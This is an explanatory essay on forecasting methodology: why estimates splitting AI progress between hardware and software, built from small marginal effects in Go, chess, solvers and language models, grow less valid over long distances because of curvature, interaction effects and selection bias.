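# Why estimates of hardware and software contributions to AI progress become less valid over long distances

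## The question and why distance matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves when people run it on more or better machines, and when they write better programs or collect better data. Forecasters often divide past progress between these two causes, hardware and software, and then project each forward. The question is how much of the improvement between systems built many years apart came from each.

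Forecasters want to know how much hardware and software have each contributed to AI progress because the two may not keep growing at the same pace. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and so has the computing power behind those agents. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) point out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that it is unclear whether computing power can keep growing at that rate through 2030. If its growth slows, a forecaster who credits hardware with most of the past gains should, other things equal, expect a sharper slowdown in AI progress than one who credits software.

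The same problem came up in November 2026, when OpenAI published the prediction errors of 13 language models trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Such a curve doesn't show the cause, which strongly affects what comes next. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several explanations for a jump in the abilities of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic had put an unusually large amount of computing power into one round of training, it had brought future capabilities forward and could not keep up the pace. If AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast, the jump could be the start of a feedback loop, though Todd did not think this was happening.

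Some forecasters estimate how much of AI progress comes from software and how much from hardware. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland's best guess is that software accounts for about 55% of progress, and *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share from algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80%. Both are guesses about recent years. Such estimates become less valid when applied to decades of progress, or across many powers of ten in computing power.

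### Small changes and large ones

Let P(H, S) be the performance of hardware H running software S on some fixed measure, such as a rating in a board game or a score on a set of exam questions. The choice of measure affects how much progress is attributed to hardware and how much to software. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss, the error of a language model after its first stage of training, does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A forecaster who uses this loss as the measure will therefore miss any software progress in the later stage.

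In a made-up example, a laptop from 2008 needs 60 minutes to export a home video. With a processor that runs 10% faster and the same editing program, the export takes about 55 minutes. The time saved is the marginal effect of hardware, meaning the change in performance from a small change in H while S stays fixed. If an update to the program saves three minutes on the old laptop, those three minutes are the marginal effect of software.

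In 2023, the owner has a new editing program and a new laptop that can carry out twenty times as many operations per second, and the export takes one minute. Hardware's long-run contribution is its share of this sixtyfold improvement. Distance is how far apart the two setups are, which can be measured in years (fifteen) or in multiples of computing power (twenty).

Extrapolating from the marginal effect of faster hardware can give a badly wrong estimate of its long-run contribution, even if each step sounds reasonable. For example, a processor that was 10% faster made the export 10% faster, so one might infer that a laptop with twenty times the power would make it twenty times faster, leaving a factor of three for software.

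### What people count as hardware and software

Part of the confusion comes from the term "hardware progress," which can mean that operations get cheaper, that budgets get larger, or that each training run uses more compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). These three kinds of progress happen at very different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the compute in frontier training runs has grown 5-fold a year since 2020.

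The figures are roughly consistent, since 1.49 times 3.5 is about 5.2, although they do not all cover the same years. Taken at face value, they imply that about three quarters of the growth in compute, counted in doublings, came from higher spending and only a quarter from better value for money. A forecaster who projects "hardware" at 5-fold a year is therefore mostly projecting budgets, and a budget that grows 3.5-fold a year is more than 500 times larger after five years. Performance per dollar has also improved unevenly. Epoch AI found that it was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Estimates over very short distances have problems too.

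"Software progress" is just as mixed. It includes algorithms, such as the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also includes data and engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineering as writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Engineering is hard to classify because code that keeps thousands of chips busy gets more operations out of the same machines, so one analyst may count the gain as software and another as hardware.

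Data may be the largest of these. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their algorithms do not seem different enough to explain that gap. Better data, including text written by other models, is one possible explanation for the rest. DistilBERT, an early small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. If so, someone who attributes all software progress to algorithms would be forecasting the wrong thing.

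### The warning from AI Impacts

AI Impacts is a research group that collects evidence on how and when advanced AI might arrive. Early in 2015 it published *Research topic*, a list of projects on how AI progress depends on hardware and software. The group's archive (AI Impacts, 2015) places the list between posts dated 11 and 27 February, about a year before a computer program beat one of the world's best Go players. Most of the evidence available at the time came from board games.

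One of the projects was to use existing performance figures to split past progress between hardware and software. In AI Impacts' example, researchers would find how much stronger a single Go program gets with more hardware, and how much computer Go as a whole improved over a longer period. They would then use the growth in hardware over that period to calculate how much of the improvement came from hardware, assuming that its effect stayed close to the one measured on the single program.

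Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each doubling of hardware adds 100 points to a program's Elo rating, which ranks players by their results against each other. If hardware doubles ten times over some decades and the best programs gain 2,000 points, we would attribute 1,000 of those points to hardware and the other 1,000 to software.

This takes little work, which is much of its appeal. Programs often run unchanged on slightly better machines, and programmers often write improved versions for the machines they already have, so published results may already contain both marginal effects. AI Impacts very roughly guessed that the project would take 100 hours, compared with 2,000 for the more direct test of giving a modern researcher a problem and a computer from the 1980s. It rated the direct test only a little more valuable, at 9 out of 10 against 8. Researchers still use the same kind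 of subtraction. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen about 5- to 10-fold a year, and then tried to separate the effects of competition between sellers, better hardware and better algorithms.

AI Impacts added a caution to its own method: in general, "these estimates will be less valid over larger distances". It gave two reasons.

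First, the effect of hardware or software drifts away from its marginal value. In the Go example, if the first five doublings add 100 points each and the next five add only 50 each, hardware's true contribution is 750 points, or 37.5% of the total instead of half. Because software's share is calculated as the remainder, it rises from 50% to 62.5% without any new evidence about software, and any error in one input's share produces an opposite error in the other's.

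The drift can also go the other way. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) raises the possibility that extra hardware makes whole new tasks feasible, which a test of one program on one old task would miss. Software can gain value with distance too. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a neural network works on each piece of text. It might save only about 10% of the compute in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP, yet make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. The size of the software gain therefore depends on how much compute grew between the systems being compared. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare models only months apart, and that the distortion in their own figures is therefore small.

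The other reason is that software may make poor use of hardware it wasn't designed for. In the laptop example, the old editing program runs on the 2023 machine, but it uses only one of the eight processor cores and doesn't use the graphics chip, so the export takes 15 minutes. The new program runs on the 2008 machine, but it was built around a graphics chip that the machine lacks, so the export takes 40 minutes. New hardware alone gives a factor of 4, and new software alone gives 1.5. Their product is 6, but the actual improvement was 60. The remaining factor of 10 comes from using the new hardware and software together, which the shortcut hid by attributing a factor of 20 to hardware and 3 to software.

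These two problems call for different remedies. If the returns to hardware change as machines get larger, one can run the old Go program on much larger machines and measure the change. But if the old program cannot use the new machine, one cannot measure its performance there without rewriting it, and the rewritten program is no longer quite the old software.

### Trading hardware for software

When AI Impacts drew up this agenda, it pictured human-level AI as something that needs a certain amount of hardware and a certain amount of software. *How AI timelines are estimated* (Grace, 9 February 2015) had already described this picture. About half of the published timeline estimates that the group had found extrapolated hardware, usually until it matched the human brain, and some then added a guess for how long the software would take.

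Grace objected that different mixtures can often produce the same behaviour. In Go, a strong program called MoGo with enough hardware for 64 simulations could play as well as a weak one called FatMan with enough for 1,024. (FatMan's simulations probably took less hardware each, so the real gap in hardware was smaller than sixteenfold.)

On a chart with hardware on one axis and software on the other, a curve can connect all the combinations that perform equally well. Economists call this an indifference curve. Each level of performance has its own curve, including human-level AI. Engineers might reach the human-level curve with far more hardware than a brain has, or with far less. In chess they needed far less, because people can program a chess player more efficiently than evolution did.

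The shape of the curve affects how well hardware trends predict when human-level AI will arrive. If it takes a great deal of clever software to replace a little hardware, human-level AI should arrive at around the same level of hardware however good the software is, so hardware trends are a good guide. They are a poor guide if a little clever software can replace a great deal of hardware. Grace knew of no strong evidence either way, and had seen data on such curves only for parts of chess and Go. In April, Grace (2015) again thought the answer was probably between the extremes, with both hardware and software somewhat helpful.

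The slope of the curve at any point is −(∂P/∂S)/(∂P/∂H), the marginal effect of software divided by the marginal effect of hardware, with a minus sign because more of one means less of the other is needed. Its size tells us how much hardware a small software improvement can replace at that point. A measurement on one Go program in one year helps to estimate the slope at one point, but the slope may be very different at the distant mixtures of hardware and software that a forecaster cares about.

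AI Impacts called the picture plausible but listed five ways it might be inadequate. The most basic is that "hardware" and "software" may not be measurable enough for a given level of each to correspond to a consistent level of performance. Performance may also depend heavily on other things, such as the exact kind of hardware or software progress, or the training data available. Most current estimates count data as software, even though data does not behave like an algorithm.

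Progress may also differ between problems and between measures of performance. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives some evidence of this. It estimates that the compute needed for a fixed performance usually falls 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year on text prediction and two question-answering benchmarks, but apparently more than tenfold a year on mathematics and coding. So even for one year, there may be no single share of progress that is due to software.

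The fourth worry is that indifference curves exist in some sense but are too inconsistent to be worth reasoning about. The last is about which mixtures of hardware and software people can actually build. In the simple picture, engineers can build every mixture up to the levels of hardware and software they have reached, so the possible mixtures form a rectangle that grows as those levels rise. AI Impacts thought that the real region might be more complicated. In the laptop example, the old program with full use of the new graphics chip lies inside the rectangle, but nobody can run it.

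AI Impacts did not claim to know how serious any of these problems were. It suggested assuming a model like this one, measuring the quantities in it, and revising the model if the measurements made no sense.

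## Measuring the effect of a small change in hardware or software

AI Impacts' method starts from a sound measurement. Running one program on slightly more compute, or successive programs on the same machine, changes only one thing at a time, so any improvement can be attributed to that change. AI Impacts noted that some of this work already existed. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) had gathered the easiest-to-find records of how fast algorithms improve and, where the records allowed, estimated software's contribution by the same kind of subtraction.

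### Chess and Go

Most of Grace's hardware measurements come from board games, because Elo ratings are a convenient measure of players' strength. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, which is 50% for equal players, about 64% for a lead of 100 points and about 76% for a lead of 200.

Two programmers limited how many simulated games their Go program, Pachi, could play out before each move. The number of simulated games is a very good proxy for compute. They measured Pachi's rating against another program as they raised the limit, and a separate project did much the same with two other programs. In the middle of the range, each doubling of compute added about 100 rating points, so a program would beat a copy of itself with half the compute about 65% of the time. Further doublings added less.

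Over three decades, Go programs improved by about one stone a year, where a stone is one extra move that the weaker player gets at the start. Grace judged that hardware could account for around half of this. We can reconstruct that estimate by assuming that hardware doubles every two years, adding about 50 Elo points a year, and that a stone is worth about 100 points. Hardware would then add about half a stone a year.

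Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, but the effect of doubling processor speed is harder to measure. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Up to a rating of about 2,000, searching one move deeper added about 200 points and required roughly six times the speed, which works out to 77 points per doubling. Above 2,000, the gains shrank. By 2008, the Swedish Chess Computer Association had moved its tests to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained only 120 points from all three changes. Grace subtracted the usual effects of the extra cores and the new operating system, which left between 0 and 30 points for doubling the speed, compared with chess programmers' rule of thumb of 60.

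If hardware doubled every two years, it would account for more than three quarters of the yearly gain at 77 points per doubling, 60% at 60 points, and 30% at 30 points. "About half" therefore fairly describes the middle of a very wide range. Grace called the chess estimates very noisy and said only that they were consistent with half.

The chess records also show how easily the effects of hardware and software can be confused. On the Swedish list, all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in a single jump at the end of 2008, when the new machines arrived and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Someone with only this list could credit the whole jump to either change. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also jumped at about that time, so at least part of the gain came from software.

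Another list compared versions of Rybka on equivalent hardware, which isolates the effect of software. It put version 4.1 about 200 points above version 1.1, the best program of 2006. But even a well-measured small change can be untypical. Nearly all the software progress in those years came in one leap, and Grace warned against generalising from it to the longer term, when progress had been steadier.

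### Solvers, simulations and factoring

The cleanest software measurement in Grace's collection comes from mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers. Robert Bixby tested successive versions of the commercial solver CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,852 real problems, apparently using the same machine throughout. Software improvements alone roughly doubled the speed of some mixed integer programming solvers each year.

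Bixby reported that algorithms for linear programming, a related class of problems, became 3,300 times faster while machines became 1,600 times faster. Counted in doublings, software's share is 52%, which is again about half, but people had singled out these problems after seeing fast progress on them.

The physics simulations have the same weakness. Simulations of magnetic fusion owed about as much to better methods as to better hardware. In simulations of magnetic materials between 1970 and 1995, faster computers contributed three powers of ten and better algorithms another seven, so hardware accounted for only 30% of the improvement, measured in powers of ten. Both examples come from a document that made the case for funding large simulations, which was a reason to choose impressive ones.

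Grace did not divide progress in factoring large numbers into primes between hardware and software. The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year, from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222. But the computing effort behind each record rose about ten-thousand-fold after 1990, and the methods also changed. Grace had no data series in which only the effort or only the methods changed.

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms across the six domains had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so software's share was between a third and a half. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats this range "with low confidence" and adds that nobody had updated the data points behind it since 2013. For machine learning, one of the six domains, Grace's data mostly show accuracy levelling off in tasks such as transcription and translation, and they predate the language models that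 forecasters now care about.

### Measuring software in units of compute

Game ratings don't apply to language models, so researchers usually express software gains as reductions in the compute needed. The compute-equivalent gain of new software is the factor by which compute would have to increase for the old software to perform as well.

Suppose an old training recipe needs 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain exam score and a new one needs 10²¹. The new recipe's compute-equivalent gain is 4. If a company trains a model with the new recipe and 3 × 10²² FLOP, the model's effective compute is 4 × 3 × 10²² = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, because the old recipe would have needed that much to do as well. The old recipe is called the reference software. An effective compute figure means little without knowing the reference software, just as an inflation-adjusted price means little without knowing the base year.

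The unit is convenient because hardware and software gains multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of compute behind the largest training runs at about 4-fold a year, and the growth of effective compute, which also includes better algorithms, at a conservative 10-fold a year. This implies that better algorithms provide a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

Running an old chess program on a faster machine gives it more compute while it plays. The equivalent for language models is training a larger model with the same recipe.

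### Two ways to estimate the gain from existing models

Ideally, researchers would train models with both the 2020 and 2026 recipes. Large training runs are too expensive for that, so most estimates apply one of two approaches to models that companies have already released.

One method is to fix a level of capability and track how much compute models need to reach it. Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It requires few assumptions, but each line is usually based on only a handful of models, and a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

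The result also depends on the choice of benchmark and performance threshold. For image classifiers, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that these choices could change the estimated pace of software progress about tenfold. Early models can reach an easy threshold with somewhat more compute, so software seems to matter little, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, which makes software seem to explain nearly everything.

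Inefficient models cause a similar problem. Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* drew the objection that its results depended heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The developers of these models are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for weak algorithms, so almost any later model looks like a large advance over them. Later models do catch up using less compute, but this is different from progress in the best available software.

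The other approach is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their errors in predicting text. They started from a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's error L to its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that scaling cannot remove, and the other letters are constants to fit. The formula is then modified to multiply N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year. In effect, each parameter and each word of data counts for more in a later year, and fitting the formula gives an estimate of how much more.

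The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this trend implied that better algorithms had improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation because their data contained no gain of even 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years.

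"Algorithmic progress in language models" also splits the improvement between pairs of models using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each change adds over every order in which the changes could have been made. Using the same fitted curve for both pairs, the paper estimates that algorithms accounted for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 neural network to a 2016 LSTM, and 5% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 a year later.

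### The *Rosetta Stone* estimate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, came closer to the method that Grace had used for games. They first combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models, on which GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Then they assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k ln F + b

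where k is the value of more compute and b is the quality of the software.

To find k, they compared models within three of Meta's families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The models in a family share a recipe and differ in size, so k measures the marginal effect of hardware. Its average was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 to a model's capability. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Getting the same yearly gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

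The estimate of 6 could easily be 4 or 20, depending on which model family is used to calculate k. For LLaMA 3.1, k was only 0.12. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so software must account for more of the progress. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50. The researchers didn't know why LLaMA 3.1 was different and trusted its value less, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate of k is based on about a dozen models.

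Software's share of progress is less sensitive to k than the yearly multiplier is. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, and software contributed 0.297 of that, or 54%. The share would be 47% with k from LLaMA 2 and 73% with k from LLaMA 3.1. These shares are rough because the two trends come from slightly different sets of models, but the estimate that software contributed about half of progress is still more reliable than the estimate of the yearly multiplier.

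### How far apart the estimates are

The table lists the main estimates for language models, most of which Epoch AI collected in its 2026 review. The estimates mainly cover the first stage of training.

| Estimate | Approach | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× |
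| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | k from model families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | One regression on all models | 20× | 7–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed capability | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher, 2025 | Fixed capability | 16× | 2–200× (around a best guess of 20×) |

The range for the 2024 study is much wider than the published one because Epoch AI recalculated it with updated data. The estimates in the review run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and led both studies above, attributes this spread mainly to a lack of good data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Hardly any public data exist on the compute used in later stages of training, so the estimates miss much of what happens in those stages. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave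 roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

Reports therefore give quite different estimates of how fast efficiency grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3- to 60-fold. Efficiency grows more slowly than training compute or about as fast at the low end of these estimates, and much faster at the high end.

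The two contributions can also be estimated from how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that hardware lowered this price about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms about 3-fold for models that anyone can download, though the result depended strongly on the score chosen. Measured in doublings, software accounts for about four fifths of the fall. Its share is this large partly because "hardware" here means only cheaper operations and excludes larger budgets, which don't lower the price of a given score.

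### When better software and more compute go together

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the 2024 fit treats software quality as a function of the date alone, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good software in a given year. Some are clearly ahead of others, and these differences would only add noise if they were unrelated to the size of training runs. But laboratories choose how much to spend after seeing how good their algorithms are, so the statistical models are biased in a way that more data would not fix.

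Suppose that laboratories with better software train on less data, because they can lead the market without more. The largest runs then tend to have worse software, and their results look disappointing for their size. The regression therefore underestimates the effect of scale and attributes too much of the improvement over time to software. If the laboratories with the best software also have the most data, it attributes too little to software. Whitfill proved that, under mild assumptions, the direction of the bias depends only on the sign of the correlation between software quality and the amount of data, and thought that either sign was plausible.

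The error could be large. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β, the exponent on data in the scaling law, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. They divide by this exponent to calculate the rate of software progress, so a first guess is that their rate is about nine times too high. Correcting the whole 2.7-fold yearly gain by that factor would leave only about 12% a year. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, Whitfill found that a correlation of −0.5 raised the estimate to 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 lowered it to 16.5%.

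The ninefold figure is weak evidence by itself. Whitfill called it very much a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Still, in the Epoch AI review, Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The *Rosetta Stone* method is less exposed to this problem because it measures the value of compute within model families that share a training recipe. Its estimate of software progress is higher than the 2024 study's, which is some evidence against a ninefold overstatement in that study, although the two cover different years and use different measures. The method's weakness is that it relies on a few families to represent the whole field.

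*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to measure the differences between developers directly. It fits the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with a separate efficiency term for each major developer. It found that some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. After adjusting for these differences, the progress shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or between 3- and 4-fold a year. So a partial correction for Whitfill's problem still gives a result close to the common estimate of about 3-fold a year.

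Controlling for the developer removes only part of the bias, because each developer's term stays constant over time and a single company's models also differed greatly. Even with the developer and the date held fixed, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. The bias remains if companies use their best recipes for larger or smaller training runs than their other recipes. Mertens and colleagues found a hint, though not a statistically significant one, that developers of larger models were less efficient, which would make software progress look too fast.

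Their results also depend heavily on which models one compares. Compute rose nearly 5,000-fold among the highest-scoring models, and this increase alone could account for the entire improvement. The compute needed to pass a low threshold, measured by the smallest models that could pass it, fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold once smaller developers are included.

### The assumption that every scale gains equally

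The statistical fits also assume that better software acts as the same multiplier at every amount of compute, and this assumption matters more over longer distances. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, each improvement shifts the whole line to the left without changing its slope. The 2024 study multiplies large and small models' parameters by the same yearly factor, and the *Rosetta Stone* estimate lets b rise but keeps k fixed.

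An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* considers what happens if software changes k instead. The algebra is short. If old software follows C = k₁ ln F + b₁ and new software follows C = k₂ ln F + b₂, the compute-equivalent gain G at compute F is given by

ln G = (b₂ − b₁)/k₁ + (k₂/k₁ − 1) ln F

When the slopes are equal, the last term is zero and the gain is the same at every compute scale. When the new slope is steeper, the gain grows with compute, so the rate of software progress is only defined at a specified scale.

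For example, suppose that old software gains 0.4 units of capability for every tenfold increase in compute, new software gains 0.5, and they perform equally well at 10²¹ FLOP. Switching to the new software is then equivalent to using 3.2 times as much compute with the old software at 10²³ FLOP, and 10 times as much at 10²⁵. Below 10²¹ FLOP, the new software performs worse than the old. The capability gained by switching at a fixed compute budget doubles from 0.2 units at 10²³ FLOP to 0.4 at 10²⁵. This difference matters for forecasts in which software keeps improving while hardware stays roughly fixed.

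We can't tell from the published data which picture is right. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their model in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well as the version they chose. The 2025 study couldn't test this because it had too few leading models trained with widely different amounts of compute, so others have turned to experiments.

The choice hardly matters over short distances. In the example, doubling the compute changes the software gain by 19%, which would be smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate in the table. Increasing the compute by a factor of 10,000 changes the gain tenfold.

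## Adding small effects up over many years

A forecaster who has measured the effects of one doubling of hardware and one year of software improvement still has to add them up over decades. The sum is accurate for some shapes of the function P(H, S), the performance of hardware H running software S, but badly wrong for others.

### When distance does no harm

Suppose that performance follows

ln P = a ln H + b ln S + constant

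where S is some measure of software quality. Doubling the hardware multiplies performance by 2^a, however good the hardware already is and whatever software runs on it. If a is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in hardware makes performance ten times better. If performance improved fortyfold in all, software must have contributed the other factor of 4, and hardware's share, counted in doublings, is 62%. Someone who measured a in 1980 and someone who measured it in 2020 would get the same answer.

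This works for two reasons. First, no term contains both H and S, so hardware adds the same amount whichever software runs on it, and there is only one way to split the improvement. Second, each term is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a slope measured over one doubling also holds over twenty doublings. If the hardware term were curved, the split would still be unique, but we would need the whole curve to calculate it instead of one slope.

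The *Rosetta Stone* estimate assumes this form for language models, with capability in place of ln P.

### What a sum of marginal effects leaves out

For other functions, a second-order expansion shows what goes wrong. If hardware changes by ΔH and software by ΔS, performance changes by approximately

ΔP ≈ P_H ΔH + P_S ΔS + ½P_HH (ΔH)² + ½P_SS (ΔS)² + P_HS ΔH ΔS

P_H and P_S are the marginal effects at the starting point. P_HH and P_SS measure curvature, which is how fast each marginal effect changes as its own input grows. P_HS measures how fast the marginal effect of software changes as hardware grows. The last term, P_HS ΔH ΔS, is the interaction.

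A forecaster who adds up the marginal effects of hardware and software omits everything else, including the curvature of each effect and the interaction between the two. The shortcut that AI Impacts described keeps only hardware's marginal effect and attributes the rest to software, even the curvature of hardware's effect and the whole interaction.

If ΔH and ΔS both double, the first two terms double and the other three quadruple. The error relative to the estimate therefore roughly doubles each time the distance doubles, so a split that is accurate over two years can be inaccurate over twenty. Over very long distances, this expansion also becomes inaccurate, because it leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the distance or faster.

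### When each doubling is worth less than the last

Suppose the first doubling of hardware adds 100 points to a chess program's rating and each later doubling adds 5 points fewer than the one before. Extrapolating from the first doubling gives 200 points instead of 195 after two doublings, 1,000 instead of 775 after ten, and 2,000 instead of 1,050 after twenty. Grace's chess records show a similar decline in the gain from each doubling.

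One can correct for curvature by measuring each doubling separately. Otherwise it ends up in the remainder, as in the Go example.

Economists have had this problem when measuring productivity, the part of economic growth that remains after they subtract the effects of more labour and capital. *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001) describes a study by Prucha and Nadiri of the US electrical machinery industry, where productivity grew by 1.99% a year between 1960 and 1980. Prucha and Nadiri attributed only 35% of this growth to technical innovation and 42% to economies of scale, meaning that output rose more than in proportion to the inputs.

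### When the value of software depends on compute

Interaction is harder to deal with, because it belongs to neither input. In an invented example, new software with compute C performs as well as old software with compute C·f(C), where

f(C) = 4·(C/C₀)^0.25

and C₀ is the compute available at the start. The compute-equivalent gain of the new software is therefore 4 at first, and it grows about 1.8-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

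Over the following years, compute rises 10,000-fold and everyone switches to the new software. The gain from the software is now 4 × 10,000^0.25 = 40, so the new setup performs as well as the old software would with 10,000 × 40 = 400,000 times the original compute.

A forecaster at the start would have measured a software gain of 4. Multiplying it by the 10,000-fold growth in compute gives 40,000, which is too low by a factor of 10. We can see where that factor comes from by writing effective compute E as

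ln(E/C₀) = ln(C/C₀) + s·ln 4 + 0.25·s·ln(C/C₀)

where s is 0 for the old software and 1 for the new. With either program, this is a straight line in ln C, so the example contains no curvature. The missing factor comes entirely from the last term, which is zero unless both the compute and the software change.

The table shows the same example over different distances. The last two columns give software's share of the gain, counted in doublings, if one switches the software before or after increasing the compute.

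| Growth in compute | True gain in effective compute | Starting effects multiplied | Software counted first | Software counted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9.5× | 8× | 62% | 69% |
| 100× | 1,265× | 400× | 19% | 36% |
| 10,000× | 400,000× | 40,000× | 11% | 29% |
| 100 million× | 40 billion× | 400 million× | 6% | 25% |

Software's share gets smaller in the lower rows of the table because the example includes only one software improvement, however much compute grows. The order in which one counts compute and software hardly matters when compute doubles once, but when compute grows 100 million-fold, software's share is more than four times as large if one counts it last rather than first.

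There are good reasons to expect interactions like this. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives the analogy of comparing the speeds of two algorithms. Suppose one takes N² steps on a problem of size N and the other takes 1,000·N. The second is ten times slower when N is 100, equally fast when N is 1,000, and a thousand times faster when N is a million. The second algorithm is therefore worth having only once machines are powerful enough for large problems. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds a similar pattern in language models, where measured software gains depend strongly on the amount of compute.

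The interaction can also be negative. Ho and colleagues note that particular ways of splitting text into units, or particular training settings, may lose their value as models grow. If the exponent in the example were −0.25, the new software would be worth a factor of 0.4 at the larger scale, meaning it would make results worse. Multiplying the starting effects would then overstate the total gain tenfold.

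### Which change to count first

Even someone who knows the whole function exactly has to decide how much of the interaction to credit to software and how much to compute. In the 10,000-fold example, if we switch the software first, it gives a factor of 4, and the extra compute then gives a factor of 100,000 because it also makes the new software more valuable. Software's share is ln 4/ln 400,000, or 11%. If we increase the compute first, it gives a factor of 10,000 and the software then gives a factor of 40, so software's share is ln 40/ln 400,000, or 29%.

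Both calculations are sensible ways to measure software's contribution. It is a factor of 4 if we ask how much better the original systems would have been with the new program, and a factor of 40 if we ask how much today's systems would lose by going back to the old one.

A popular compromise, the Shapley method, is to average over the possible orders, which gives about 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu applied this method to image classifiers before Ho and colleagues used it for language models. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, built a general framework on it for economists who wanted to know how much different factors contribute to inequality.

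Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, work through what the averaging does to an interaction. In their example, the outcome is

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₂X₃

X₁ gets β₁X₁ in every order. The product β₃X₂X₃ appears only when both X₂ and X₃ are present, so whichever of the two comes second gets all of it. Each comes second in half of the orders, so the average gives each ½β₃X₂X₃, even though X₃ has no effect by itself.

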